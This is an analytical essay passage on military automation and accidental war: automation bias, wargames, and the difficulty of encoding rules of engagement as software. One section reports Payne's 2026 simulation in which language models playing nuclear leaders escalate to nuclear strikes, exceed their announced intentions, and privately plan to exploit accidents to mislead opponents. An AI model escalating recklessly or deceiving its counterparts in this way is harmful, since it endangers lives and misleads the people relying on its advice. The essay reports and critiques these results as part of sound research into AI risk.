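The adviser in the experiment was also wrong half of the time, which would be a very poor record for a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when people used a consistently accurate machine than when they used one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore check a very good classifier least carefully on the rare occasions when it fails, and some of the safety gained from more accurate software may be lost as a result.

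The cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how well people watch a quiet screen for hours, the task that worried John Hawley after the Patriot accidents. It also couldn't detect people who missed something because the machine raised no alarm. On the other hand, real operators know their equipment, can often query a track again, and have far stronger reasons to be careful than a student earning 0.1% of a course grade.

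Automation can also reduce the number of people who have a chance to notice each targeting error. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

### Machine speed and signals between governments

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes a wargame in which players chose how much autonomy to give their forces. The players used these settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

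Giving a weapon more autonomy is risky, so it can signal resolve. A government that lets its ships fire without asking warns its rival not to come close. But this works only if the rival knows the ships are in automatic mode, and a destroyer in that mode looks the same from outside as one under manual control. The government also gives up some control that it may later want back. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. An aircraft flying past with its radar off might be meant to calm things down, but software may have no rule for recognizing that.

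*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system can be more credible because humans have less control over it. This gives governments a reason to automate even if they understand the danger, which is that leaders would also find it harder to back out after a false alarm.

RAND's wargame is weak evidence about how often any of this would happen. It was a single exploratory game, so it can't show how the same players would have behaved with slower machines. Designers and umpires also decide how the machines in a wargame act, so any escalation by a fast system partly reflects how they expected fast systems to behave. The game is better evidence that players can find reasons to hand over control, because the players made those decisions themselves.

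### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran wargames in which national security professionals faced a crisis in which one of their side's aircraft was shot down (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). He explains in War on the Rocks that the games were nearly identical, except that some groups learned that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. The groups that had lost a drone escalated less, and he checked the result with a survey experiment.

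Lin-Greenberg's explanation, in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, is that a state that loses a drone has lost a machine and not a person, so it has less reason to retaliate. President Trump's decision to cancel a strike on Iran in 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, fits this pattern. But governments are also more willing to take risks when they stand to lose only machines. In an earlier abstract, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones lead states to use force more often but limit how far each crisis escalates.

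These effects oppose each other, and the net result depends on R, the average number of further engagements that each engagement provokes. Suppose R is 0.8 for crewed aircraft, so one incident leads to an expected total of five engagements. If drones halve R to 0.4 but double the number of incidents, the expected total falls from 5 to 3.3. If R starts at 0.4 instead, the same two changes raise the total from 1.7 to 2.5. Replacing pilots with drones is therefore most useful between rivals who already tend to retaliate, and it could increase the number of engagements between rivals who don't.

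The restraint also depends on correct identification. A crew that thinks shooting down drones is fairly safe will need less evidence before it fires, and may eventually shoot down a piloted aircraft that it mistook for a drone.

Lin-Greenberg's players were responding to the loss of a machine, but in the accidents that matter most here, a machine kills people and its owner says the attack was unintended. The victim's government might accept this, because a software fault is some evidence that nobody ordered the attack. Pakistan did not retaliate in 2022 partly because the Indian missile looked like a mistake. But any attacker could use the same excuse, and the government that switched the weapon on is still responsible for it.

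Lin-Greenberg's method would be well suited to testing whether people respond differently when an attacker blames a faulty program rather than a careless officer. Every group could face the same attack with the same number of deaths, but hear only one of the two excuses. Some groups could also receive the weapon's data logs, to test whether evidence makes the excuse more believable. The results would help governments decide what their automated weapons should record.

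### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 researchers began to replace the human players in wargames with language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate, though Payne describes its conflict scenarios as simplified. The models it tested are now several generations old.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, published a longer simulation in February 2026. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

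On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won.

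| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games reaching 450 or more | Games reaching 850 or more | Games reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

A score of 450 stands for a limited nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The table includes only wins against other models.

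Payne's most quotable result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. He counts any action rated 450 or more, but the options at 850 and 950 are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If all three came from separate games that went no further, the share of games with actual nuclear use would fall to 81%, which is still very high for something no government has done since 1945.

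### What the rules and prompts rewarded

Payne's rules favour escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. The models never chose the eight options for making concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate. A simpler explanation is that a side that conceded lost territory and got nothing in return. Outside the game, concessions can bring a ceasefire or an end to sanctions, and in 1996 the United States paid to settle Iran's case over flight 655.

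The rules also made nuclear war less destructive than a real one would be. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model that attacked first could therefore win, while a real government would have to expect retaliation from submarines and any other forces that survived.

The written scenarios pushed in the same direction. Most warned that backing down would lose allies, invite challenges around the world or destroy the regime. One told the model that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear strike and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, when Gemini did so on the fourth turn of that scenario. It is hard to say how much of that choice was Gemini's own inclination and how much was compliance with the prompt.

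But the rules can't fully explain the results, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. If a government relied on such a model for advice, that advice would reflect the model's tendencies as well as its knowledge.

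GPT-5.2's restraint also seemed to depend on the deadline. The median of its highest action per game was 175 without a deadline, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one. Payne concludes that testers should check models under different time limits, because a model that looks safe with plenty of time may not be safe without it. The advice is sensible, but his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios with higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime. He would need to run the same scenario with and without a deadline. He acknowledges the problem but thinks the deadlines are the more likely cause.

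### Accidents in Payne's simulation

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just an announcement, the simulation had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The simulation told the side that had the accident that the change was accidental, but showed its opponent only the more aggressive action.

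Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but that figure mainly reflects the accident probabilities Payne chose. If each nuclear-level action carried a 10% risk of an accident, 20 such actions would have an 88% chance of producing at least one, compared with 2% if the risk were 0.1%.

The harm an accident can do depends heavily on how far the two sides have already escalated on purpose. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament were accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing with a deadline near and ordered several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The simulation raised the order by three steps, to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The same three-step accident after an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration would have produced a nuclear threat and no explosion.

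A model could publicly tell its opponent that an action had been an accident, but Payne quotes private reasoning in which models planned to exploit the confusion instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident might make the other side think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to use the same impression to hold on to territory. A human leader might be tempted to do this too.

The opponents also had good reason to treat Claude's escalations as deliberate. Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its moves in the middle of the scale and 60% of those near the top. Accidents could explain only a small part of this, so treating these moves as deliberate would usually have been right. Pakistan could more easily believe that India's 2022 missile launch was an accident, because India did not regularly fire missiles at it without warning.

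In Payne's simulation, accidents happen when something goes wrong in carrying out a leader's decision, whereas the Vincennes and Patriot crews decided to fire because they had misidentified their targets. After a misidentification, the leader may not learn the truth for days. The simulation also allows accidents only after a model has chosen a nuclear-level action, so it can't show whether a mistaken shot in peacetime would start a war.

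Payne comes closest to testing a false alarm in the scenario that warns of an imminent nuclear strike. In one of these games, Claude first responded by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It wrote that its intelligence was only moderately reliable, and that acting on a mistake could set off the attack it had been warned about. This is similar to Petrov's reasoning in 1983. But the prompt also described destruction as certain if the model failed to act, so a model could doubt the warning only by rejecting part of its instructions.

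A better test would copy what Horowitz and Kahn did with people. Researchers could give a model a set of radar tracks with labels, some of them wrong, along with the height, course and IFF replies needed to check them. They could then count how often the model accepted wrong labels and rejected correct ones. A good score on either this test or Payne's game shouldn't reassure anyone about the other, because a model might check labels well and still escalate recklessly, or check them badly and play cautiously.

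### Where people and models agree

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models a wargame that national security experts had already played. It simulated a crisis between the United States and China, with two rounds of decisions and 21 possible actions. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the actions. The differences between them depended on which model the researchers used, though Payne sums up the study as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

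The models' decisions depended on how the researchers asked for them. Lamparth and colleagues sometimes had a model write out a discussion among the players before deciding, and sometimes asked it to state the team's actions directly. The format changed how aggressive the model was and how many actions it took. The simulated players barely responded to one another in their discussions, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not reproduce the differences between real players. An officer should be wary of treating a model's recommendation as a judgement about the crisis if it changes with the format of the request.

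People are sensitive to presentation too. One sentence about an adviser's testing made the West Point cadets trust it more. Time pressure seems to matter for both people and models, although the evidence isn't closely comparable. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and a worse view. GPT-5.2's deadline was a number of turns in a fictional crisis, and it could write any amount before each move.

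People and language models differed most clearly in their restraint. Lin-Greenberg's professionals held back when the aircraft they had lost was a drone. In every publicly known false alarm between nuclear powers, people looked for more evidence before they retaliated. Payne's models rarely backed down. After one side took an action at the level of nuclear use, the other de-escalated on its next turn in only four of 28 cases. Part of the difference must come from Payne's rules, since his models lost territory by holding back, while the officers at NORAD lost nothing by checking another radar. It would be useful to have human experts play his game, because they might be nearly as aggressive as the models.

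### Why these results can't give a probability of war

The chance of an accidental war depends on how often a crisis occurs, how often someone misidentifies an aircraft during it, how often the crew accepts the mistake and fires, and how often the other side retaliates. An experiment can estimate one of these rates only by fixing the others. Horowitz and Kahn set the advice to be wrong half of the time. Payne chose the accident rate and began every game in a crisis between two nuclear powers. Because all of those crises were severe, his games can't be used to estimate how many real ones are.

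The players also know, or could guess, that nothing is at stake. This may make people more reckless than they would be with real lives at risk, but it could also make them more careful, because they want to look responsible in front of colleagues. Language models are trained on a lot of Cold War strategy and fiction, and might treat a fictional crisis as a story that calls for a dramatic ending. Payne argues that his models behaved too differently from one another to be just replaying the Cold War. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how they would act if they thought the crisis was real.

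Even within the game, the samples are small. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. If those appearances were independent, a true rate as high as 19% would still produce none about 5% of the time. Payne could narrow that range by running a few thousand more games, since language models are cheap to test. That would give him a precise estimate of how often Claude starts an all-out nuclear war under his rules, but he would still need to find out how closely the game resembles a real crisis.

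## What rules of engagement say and why they resist being written as code

The US Standing Rules of Engagement date from June 2005 and cover American military operations outside the United States. The Department of Defense (2023) released them to the Black Vault under freedom-of-information law, with many passages missing. These include the lists of behaviour that might show that an aircraft is hostile, which a programmer would need most. The main text on self-defence is unclassified so that American officers can use it to work out common rules with allies.

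The US Standing Rules of Engagement define hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces or other people and property it has chosen to protect. Commanders judge whether force is imminent from "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time". Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

Necessity and proportionality limit the response. Necessity "exists when a hostile act occurs or when a force demonstrates hostile intent", and ends when the act or the intent does. Under proportionality, a commander may use more force than the attacker did, but the "nature, duration and scope" of that force should not exceed what a decisive response requires. If time and circumstances permit, the commander should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

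Other countries can borrow from the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which four officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote for any armed force to use. Its version of self-defence is similar, but it permits force only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a later guide with the same purpose.

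These texts are short because people have to remember them. In the Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), US Army lawyers advise their colleagues to use plain words and put one idea in each sentence. Soldiers carry a summary on a pocket card, but nobody can consult a card during an ambush, so they rely on what they have practised. In one suggested exercise, a squad runs a checkpoint while role players approach calmly, become agitated and then start shooting. Martins had argued for this kind of training in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, his thesis as an Army major, because he thought the Army relied too heavily on a "legislative" model that ignored how little people can work out under stress. Much of what soldiers know about hostile intent therefore comes from exercises, and a programmer who translated only the text into code would leave it out.

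### Words that call for judgment

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) describes three difficulties for a machine that has to follow the laws of war. The rules differ in kind, their words vary in meaning, and applying any one of them means reconciling it with many others. Schieman, who works at West Point, claims that people underestimate these problems because following rules comes so easily to humans, but doesn't claim that the problems are insoluble.

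He contrasts a computer instruction, such as "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right", with a moral rule, such as treating people with respect. The instruction leaves nothing to interpret, while the moral rule covers countless situations without listing any of them. Most laws fall between the two. Some forbid or require an action, and others only permit it. The American rules mix all of these. Commanders must report any restrictions they add, they may pursue an attacker who remains a threat, and they should give a warning if there is time. In the Operational Law Handbook, the Army's lawyers take that "should" to mean that de-escalation is optional. A programmer would have to decide how much risk the ship should accept to give the warning.

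Schieman gives "reasonable" as an example of a word with an unstable meaning. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, which can be a strict rule or forbid very little, depending on how the word is read. "Proportionality" is confusing because it has two established meanings. In self-defence, it limits force to what is needed to stop the threat. In the law on attacks during war, it compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. Both the American and the Sanremo drafters warn readers not to mix them up.

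"Imminent" is the hardest word to define for an air-defence system. In the earlier example, an unknown aircraft is 40 nautical miles from the destroyer and closing at 480 knots. A programmer might define an attack as imminent once the aircraft is two minutes away, which is 16 miles. But a fighter carrying missiles like those that hit Stark could launch them from 38 miles. If the programmer moves the line out to 38 miles, every airliner flying towards the ship at that speed will count as an imminent threat for the last four and three-quarter minutes of its approach. A captain can judge each aircraft separately, and take a fighter at 38 miles more seriously than an airliner at 16.

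### Inferring intent from behaviour

The American rules for air operations state, "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". They then give factors to consider before firing at something in the air. The aircraft may be civilian, hijacked or flown by a defector, or its crew may be lost or in distress. It may also be a drone, or have nobody in control of it.

Several of these look like an attack when seen on radar. In September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, defected by flying a MiG-25 fighter to Japan. He flew low for part of the way to avoid radar, and Japanese fighters failed to find him before he landed at a civil airport. A pilot on his way to bomb the airport might have flown much the same way.

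More precise tracking doesn't solve this. The evidence from an aircraft's behaviour changes the odds of an attack as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(behaviour if hostile) / P(behaviour if harmless)

If 80% of attackers and 80% of defectors would fly low and fast with their radios off, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing an aircraft do this does not help distinguish an attacker from a defector. Measuring the aircraft's height to the nearest foot would not change this.

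Crews can sometimes get better evidence of intent by taking an action and watching the response. The Army's lawyers say soldiers at checkpoints use signs, loudspeakers, tyre strips, laser pointers and warning shots partly to find out what a driver intends. Suppose 90% of attackers would drive on despite the warnings, but only 10% of harmless drivers would. When a driver doesn't stop, the odds that he is hostile rise by a factor of nine. If half of the harmless drivers would drive on because they didn't notice or understand the warnings, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.8. The pilot of flight 655 probably wasn't listening to the frequency on which Vincennes was warning him, so his silence was weak evidence that he was hostile.

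A machine can give warnings and time the response, but it would also need to estimate how likely a harmless crew was to receive and understand the warnings. That depends on the radio frequency, the language and how busy the pilot is. Patrols and convoys find this kind of test harder to use than soldiers at checkpoints do, because they can't prepare the road in advance.

### Rules that refer to other rules and to politics

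The American air rules refer the reader to a separate instruction for hijacked aircraft and to special orders issued for each air operation. Software can handle references like these because it can look up another document faster than a captain can.

Commanders are supposed to consider "political-military factors" when they judge hostile intent, and this instruction is much harder to encode. No file contains all of those factors, which might include a speech that morning, a rival's military exercise or a rumour that a general is about to defect. The rules for space operations include an even broader instruction, to avoid defensive actions "that could escalate hostilities". An officer who wants to jam a satellite must predict how another government will react, and experts on that government may disagree.

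The Army's lawyers explain that rules of engagement are partly meant to keep American actions from forcing an opponent to respond in "self-defense." A ship's commander therefore has to consider how the ship looks to an opponent. Turning on a fire-control radar may seem like a precaution to the crew, but the opponent may treat it as a sign of hostile intent.

The meaning of even a single sentence of law can depend on later documents. Schieman's example is a 1907 ban on killing members of an enemy nation or army "treacherously". In 1956 a US Army manual interpreted this as a ban on assassination, on outlawing an enemy and on offering a reward for one "dead or alive". A reader of the original sentence alone would probably not guess all of that. A machine could store the later interpretation, but someone would have to notice each time the accepted meaning changed.

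### Rules that conflict

Suppose the US government forbids its ships to fire towards a neighbour's coast. An engineer could code this as a line on a map that no shot may cross. But if a missile battery on that coast is about to launch at the ship, the captain's duty of self-defence overrides the ban. The software would need an exception to preserve the right of self-defence that the rules guarantee, so even this simple restriction would depend on recognising hostile intent.

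Nationality creates another conflict. American units may defend other American forces nearby on their own authority, but only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise them to defend foreign forces. Suppose an American frigate and an allied one are half a mile apart, and a missile is heading somewhere between them. Without that authorisation, the American ship's authority to fire may depend on which frigate the missile is aimed at, and neither crew can tell yet. Governments usually deal with this by granting the authority when they operate together, but this step can be forgotten, and someone must also load the permission into the software.

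Some conflicts between rules have a tie-break that is easy to program. If American and multinational rules seem to differ on self-defence, commanders refer the question to their superiors and follow the American rules until they get an answer.

Schieman describes a harder case, in which two lawful rules serve different purposes. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, local rules have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Such an attack could comply with the local rule and still defeat the convention's purpose of helping the wounded. Each level of command may weigh these considerations differently.

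### Rules that change during a crisis

In the first days of an operation the rules may change often. The Operational Law Handbook tells military lawyers to search the message traffic for changes they might have missed. It also suggests printing each new pocket card in a different colour and destroying the old ones.

Software should be easier to update than coloured card, since one message can reach every ship, but the message has to arrive and somebody has to install the right version. If each of 20 ships independently has a 98% chance of loading a change correctly, the chance that all 20 do is only 67%. A captain who missed the message may still hear on the radio that a ceasefire has begun, but the software has only what someone has loaded, as with the Patriot battery in 2003 that lacked the codes for a common friendly reply.

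A weapon may also be in flight when the rules change. In a position paper of October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that commanders must assess the lawfulness of every strike an autonomous weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC said they must also allow for any relevant change they could reasonably foresee between switching the weapon on and the strike. This is feasible for a gun that is active for a minute around a ship, but much harder for a drone that searches for hours.

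The Falklands War shows how suddenly even a clear rule can change. In 1982 Britain declared an exclusion zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the islands. On 2 May the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano was outside it, but the commander of the British task force feared that the ship would join an attack from two directions. He asked permission to attack it, ministers changed the rules, and within hours a British submarine sank the ship, killing 323 people. The zone would have been easy to encode in software, but the change in the rules would have made that code out of date by the afternoon.

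### Cases nobody foresaw

American and Sanremo rules of engagement have opposite defaults for actions they don't mention. American commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or requires higher approval. Under the Sanremo Handbook, by Cole and colleagues, commanders should assume that, beyond self-defence, they have no authority for anything the rules don't mention. An engineer adapting software from one system to the other would have to reverse its default.

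When no rule covers a situation, neither firing nor holding fire is always safe. Software that fires by default may destroy something harmless that its designers never imagined, and software that holds fire may let a new kind of attack through.

Asking a person can avoid both errors if there is time. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed North America, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command adjusted its radars to pick up slower objects. Within days, American fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. The objects had shown no hostile intent, so officials justified the shots mainly as protection for air traffic. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The objects were drifting slowly enough for the question to reach national leaders, but the leaders still probably had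 harmless balloons shot down.

A machine must also detect when a case falls outside its rules. If an unfamiliar object fits a stored target profile, the software classifies it as an ordinary target and doesn't request help.

### Why governments may prefer vague rules

Allies disagree about basic points. Cole and colleagues report that some countries regard unit self-defence as both a right and an obligation, others only as a right. Some let higher authorities limit unit self-defence. For some, "hostile act" and "hostile intent" relate to the mission rather than to self-defence. Some countries' laws may also restrict the use of deadly force in defence of other people or property.

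Suppose three allies sign a text that lets their ships respond to an "imminent attack". One government wants its captains to wait until an unidentified aircraft is 10 miles away, another would let them respond at 20 miles, and the third at 40. They can all sign because the text doesn't specify a distance. To write shared software, they would have to pick one. If each country kept its own number, two ships sailing together could treat the same aircraft differently, and the governments would have to admit that they had never agreed on what counts as imminent.

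Ministries within one country may have the same problem. A foreign ministry might worry most about shooting down an airliner, while the navy worries about losing a ship. A fixed threshold also implies how many wrong shots the government would accept to prevent one successful attack, as the earlier cost formula shows. A minister who approved that number might have to defend it to the families of dead passengers, so telling the captain to use good judgment is politically safer.

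The evidence for this political explanation is indirect. The Sanremo drafters found wide disagreement, but that doesn't prove that governments choose vague language to hide it. Countries can also manage disagreement by choosing their own rules and telling the others what they have chosen. The Sanremo handbook offers a menu of rules for this, some of which contradict one another, with blanks marked "SPECIFY" for details such as ranges, weapons and nationalities. Cole and colleagues consider sharing this information more important than agreeing on every rule.

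Writing the rules as code could therefore be useful even if nobody installed the code on a weapon. Three governments that had to fill in the same blank in the code would discover their disagreement in a meeting rather than while an aircraft is approaching.

### Permissive and restrictive rules

In a 1991 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan analysed two ways rules of engagement can fail. If they are too permissive, a unit may use force that its government didn't want and escalate a crisis, but if they are too restrictive, the unit may be vulnerable to attack. "Permissive" here refers to how readily a unit may fire, whereas in the American rules it refers to the default freedom to choose weapons and tactics.

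A simple model shows why it is hard to avoid both shooting at harmless aircraft and missing attackers. Suppose software gives every aircraft a threat score. Harmless aircraft average 0 and attackers average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the software fires at anything above 1, it shoots at 16% of harmless aircraft and misses 16% of attackers. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts the wrong shots to about 2% but lets half of the attackers through. Lowering it to 0 cuts the missed attackers to about 2% but shoots at half of the harmless aircraft. Only better information reduces both errors. If new sensors raised the attackers' average to 4, a threshold of 2 would cut each error to about 2%.

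The wording of their rules only partly explains why the crews of Stark and Vincennes made these opposite errors. A crew's threshold for firing also depends on what the crew expects and what happened to the last ship in a similar situation.

Unlike a crew, software wouldn't become more nervous after another ship's losses, which is an advantage when nervous crews are the main danger. But officials would need to remember that a setting they chose for last month's crisis was still active.

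### How an opponent could use a fixed threshold

An opponent could learn the distance at which a ship's software fires by flying a cheap drone towards the ship until the ship shot it down. More drones at different speeds and heights would reveal more of the rule. If every ship ran the same software, the results would apply to the whole fleet. The same test on a human captain would be less informative, because the next captain might decide differently.

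The opponent could then operate just outside the limit. If the software treats aircraft as hostile at 20 miles, enemy fighters could fly past at 21 miles every day until the crew stopped paying attention. If one then launched a 600-knot missile from there, the ship would have about two minutes to respond. The Belgrano had also stayed outside a published line, and ministers decided that its position no longer protected it.

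Human discretion doesn't prevent probing, though. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew close to the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea, and one came within about 30 feet. They appeared to be unarmed, and the crew held fire. John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, said that under the rules of engagement the ship could have shot them down. The Russian pilots didn't need to know the exact threshold as long as they were fairly confident that an American captain wouldn't want to start a war over a low pass.

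Governments can keep thresholds secret, and the indicators missing from the released American rules show that they already try to. They can also change the thresholds often or vary them at random. Random variation makes probing less useful, but two identical aircraft could then be treated differently, and a government would have trouble explaining to passengers' families why it had applied the stricter threshold to their flight.

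Secrecy also makes accidents more likely, because pilots with no hostile purpose may not know which areas to avoid. Navies therefore publish warning zones, which help lost or careless pilots stay away but also let hostile pilots learn how close they can come. Which effect matters more depends on whether a ship mostly meets airliners or a rival's military aircraft.

### People misread the rules too

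The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that machines might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers, who sometimes act out of anger or fear, and so could make war less cruel without being perfect. Schieman takes this objection to his own argument seriously. He also considers another, that a machine needs only to behave lawfully, whether or not it understands any law.

His reply has two parts. He first argues that following a rule means acting because of it, while a machine trained on examples of lawful behaviour might comply only by accident. This distinction matters less for preventing accidental wars than he suggests, because a rival government whose airliner is not shot down has no reason to care why the software held fire.

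His second point is stronger. A trained machine might learn a rule very close to a ban on attacking civilians, and its operators could discover the difference only in a case unlike its training examples. Schieman also describes such systems as brittle in unfamiliar situations. That part of his argument is dated, since language models have become much better at unfamiliar problems and can read a list like the one for air operations and suggest innocent explanations. But a model that can explain an exception correctly may still not apply it reliably to a live radar track. People who know the rule can also fail in unfamiliar cases.

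Ramos (2026) describes such a failure in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

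Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them, because he believes ground combat requires judgment that computers can't replace. His account shows how convincing a mistaken identification can feel, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. A person with experience, good communications and several consistent reports made the wrong decision, and nobody knows what a machine would have done with the same information. Ramos also thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped.

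He also allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. Having fewer objects around makes tracking easier, but it doesn't necessarily reveal what a pilot intends. The crews that shot down flight 655 and the British Tornado were dealing with aircraft in the sky, a simpler setting than a city street.

### Rules that are already precise

Some rules need very little interpretation. Software can check whether a ship is within 200 nautical miles of a point or whether a permission expired at midnight. Cole and colleagues also describe rules that commanders can "retain", so that nobody can use them without approval from a named level of command. That approval can cover one engagement, one area or a fixed period.

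Missile defence is the most useful case because a crew doesn't need to know why a missile is flying at its ship. The missile has nobody on board, so the crew can shoot it down even if its launch was an accident. A rule that permits fire at a certain class of incoming missile, inside a certain area and only during an attack, therefore avoids most questions about intent.

According to the ICRC, armed forces now use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually where civilians are absent or kept away, and nearly always with a person supervising who can intervene. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the targets, area, duration and scale of such weapons, and to ban those that attack people. It expects more difficulty with objects that become military targets only through their use. A radar built to guide missiles is military by design, while a school that soldiers have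 occupied may stop being a target when they leave.

Even a narrow rule depends on how the software labels an object. The Patriot crew in 2003 had a clear rule for a missile heading towards their radar, and they applied it to a Tornado that the software had labelled a missile. Tighter criteria for that label would have protected the aircraft better than a more careful definition of hostile intent.

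## Attempts to turn rules of engagement into software

A computer can't execute "engage an aircraft that shows hostile intent" as written. A programmer has to replace it with things that a ship can measure. One attempt might tell the software to fire when all five of these conditions hold:

- The aircraft is within 20 nautical miles.
- It is closing at more than 350 knots.
- It is below 15,000 feet.
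- It has sent no IFF reply, military or civil.
- It has not responded to two radio warnings.

The thresholds are invented, and so are the three aircraft below, each of them 19 miles from the ship.

| Aircraft | Closing speed | Altitude | IFF reply | Response to warnings | Conditions met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner with a faulty transponder | 380 knots | 12,000 feet | None | None; pilot is talking to air traffic control | 5 | Software fires (wrong) |
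| Attacker flying a civil route | 450 knots | 30,000 feet | Civil code | Pilot claims to be an airliner | 2 | Software holds fire (wrong) |
| Damaged friendly aircraft | 300 knots | 5,000 feet | None | None; radio is dead | 4 | Software holds fire (right) |

The friendly aircraft survives only because it is flying 50 knots too slowly to meet the speed condition. The attacker meets the fewest conditions because he chose his behaviour to look harmless, while the other two pilots could not avoid looking suspicious. Firing on any aircraft that meets four of the five conditions would therefore destroy the friendly aircraft but not the attacker.

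The programmer can adjust the rule, but each change below causes a new error.

| Change | Benefit | New error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the altitude limit to 10,000 feet | Spares the airliner | Misses an attacker at 13,000 feet |
| Raise the speed threshold to 400 knots | Spares the airliner | Misses an attacker closing at 380 knots |
| Lower the speed threshold to 250 knots | Catches slower attackers | Hits the damaged friendly aircraft |
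| Cut the range to 10 miles | Gives the airliner 95 more seconds to respond | Lets attackers launch weapons from 10 to 20 miles away |
| Ignore civil IFF codes | Catches a low, silent attacker who copies one | Hits healthy airliners whose pilots miss the warnings |
| Drop the condition on warnings | Catches a low attacker who lies on the radio | Hits the airliner even if its pilot answers |

None of these changes makes the software fire on the attacker on the civil route. For that, the programmer would have to drop the conditions on altitude, IFF and warnings. If he also raised the speed threshold to 400 knots, the software would get all three aircraft right, but it would also fire on any airliner flying normally towards the ship at 450 knots, an ordinary cruising speed. This is the worst version of the rule, yet it would pass a test that used only these three aircraft.

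### Wrong rules, wrong inputs and missing answers

If a rule of engagement treats silence as a sign of hostility, an airliner can be shot down even though the software correctly registered that nobody replied. Better sensors wouldn't prevent this because the error is in the rule.

A good rule can also fail because its inputs are wrong. Given the data that Vincennes recorded, software applying the five-condition rule would have held fire on flight 655, which was sending a civil code. But if a programmer had added an exception for Iranian military codes, and the software had relied on the supervisor's mistaken Mode II report, it could have fired. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a machine has to classify a situation before it can apply any coded rule. The 2003 Patriot accident involved both a bad rule and a wrong input. The classification criteria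 were badly written, so the crew applied a reasonable rule to a mislabeled target.

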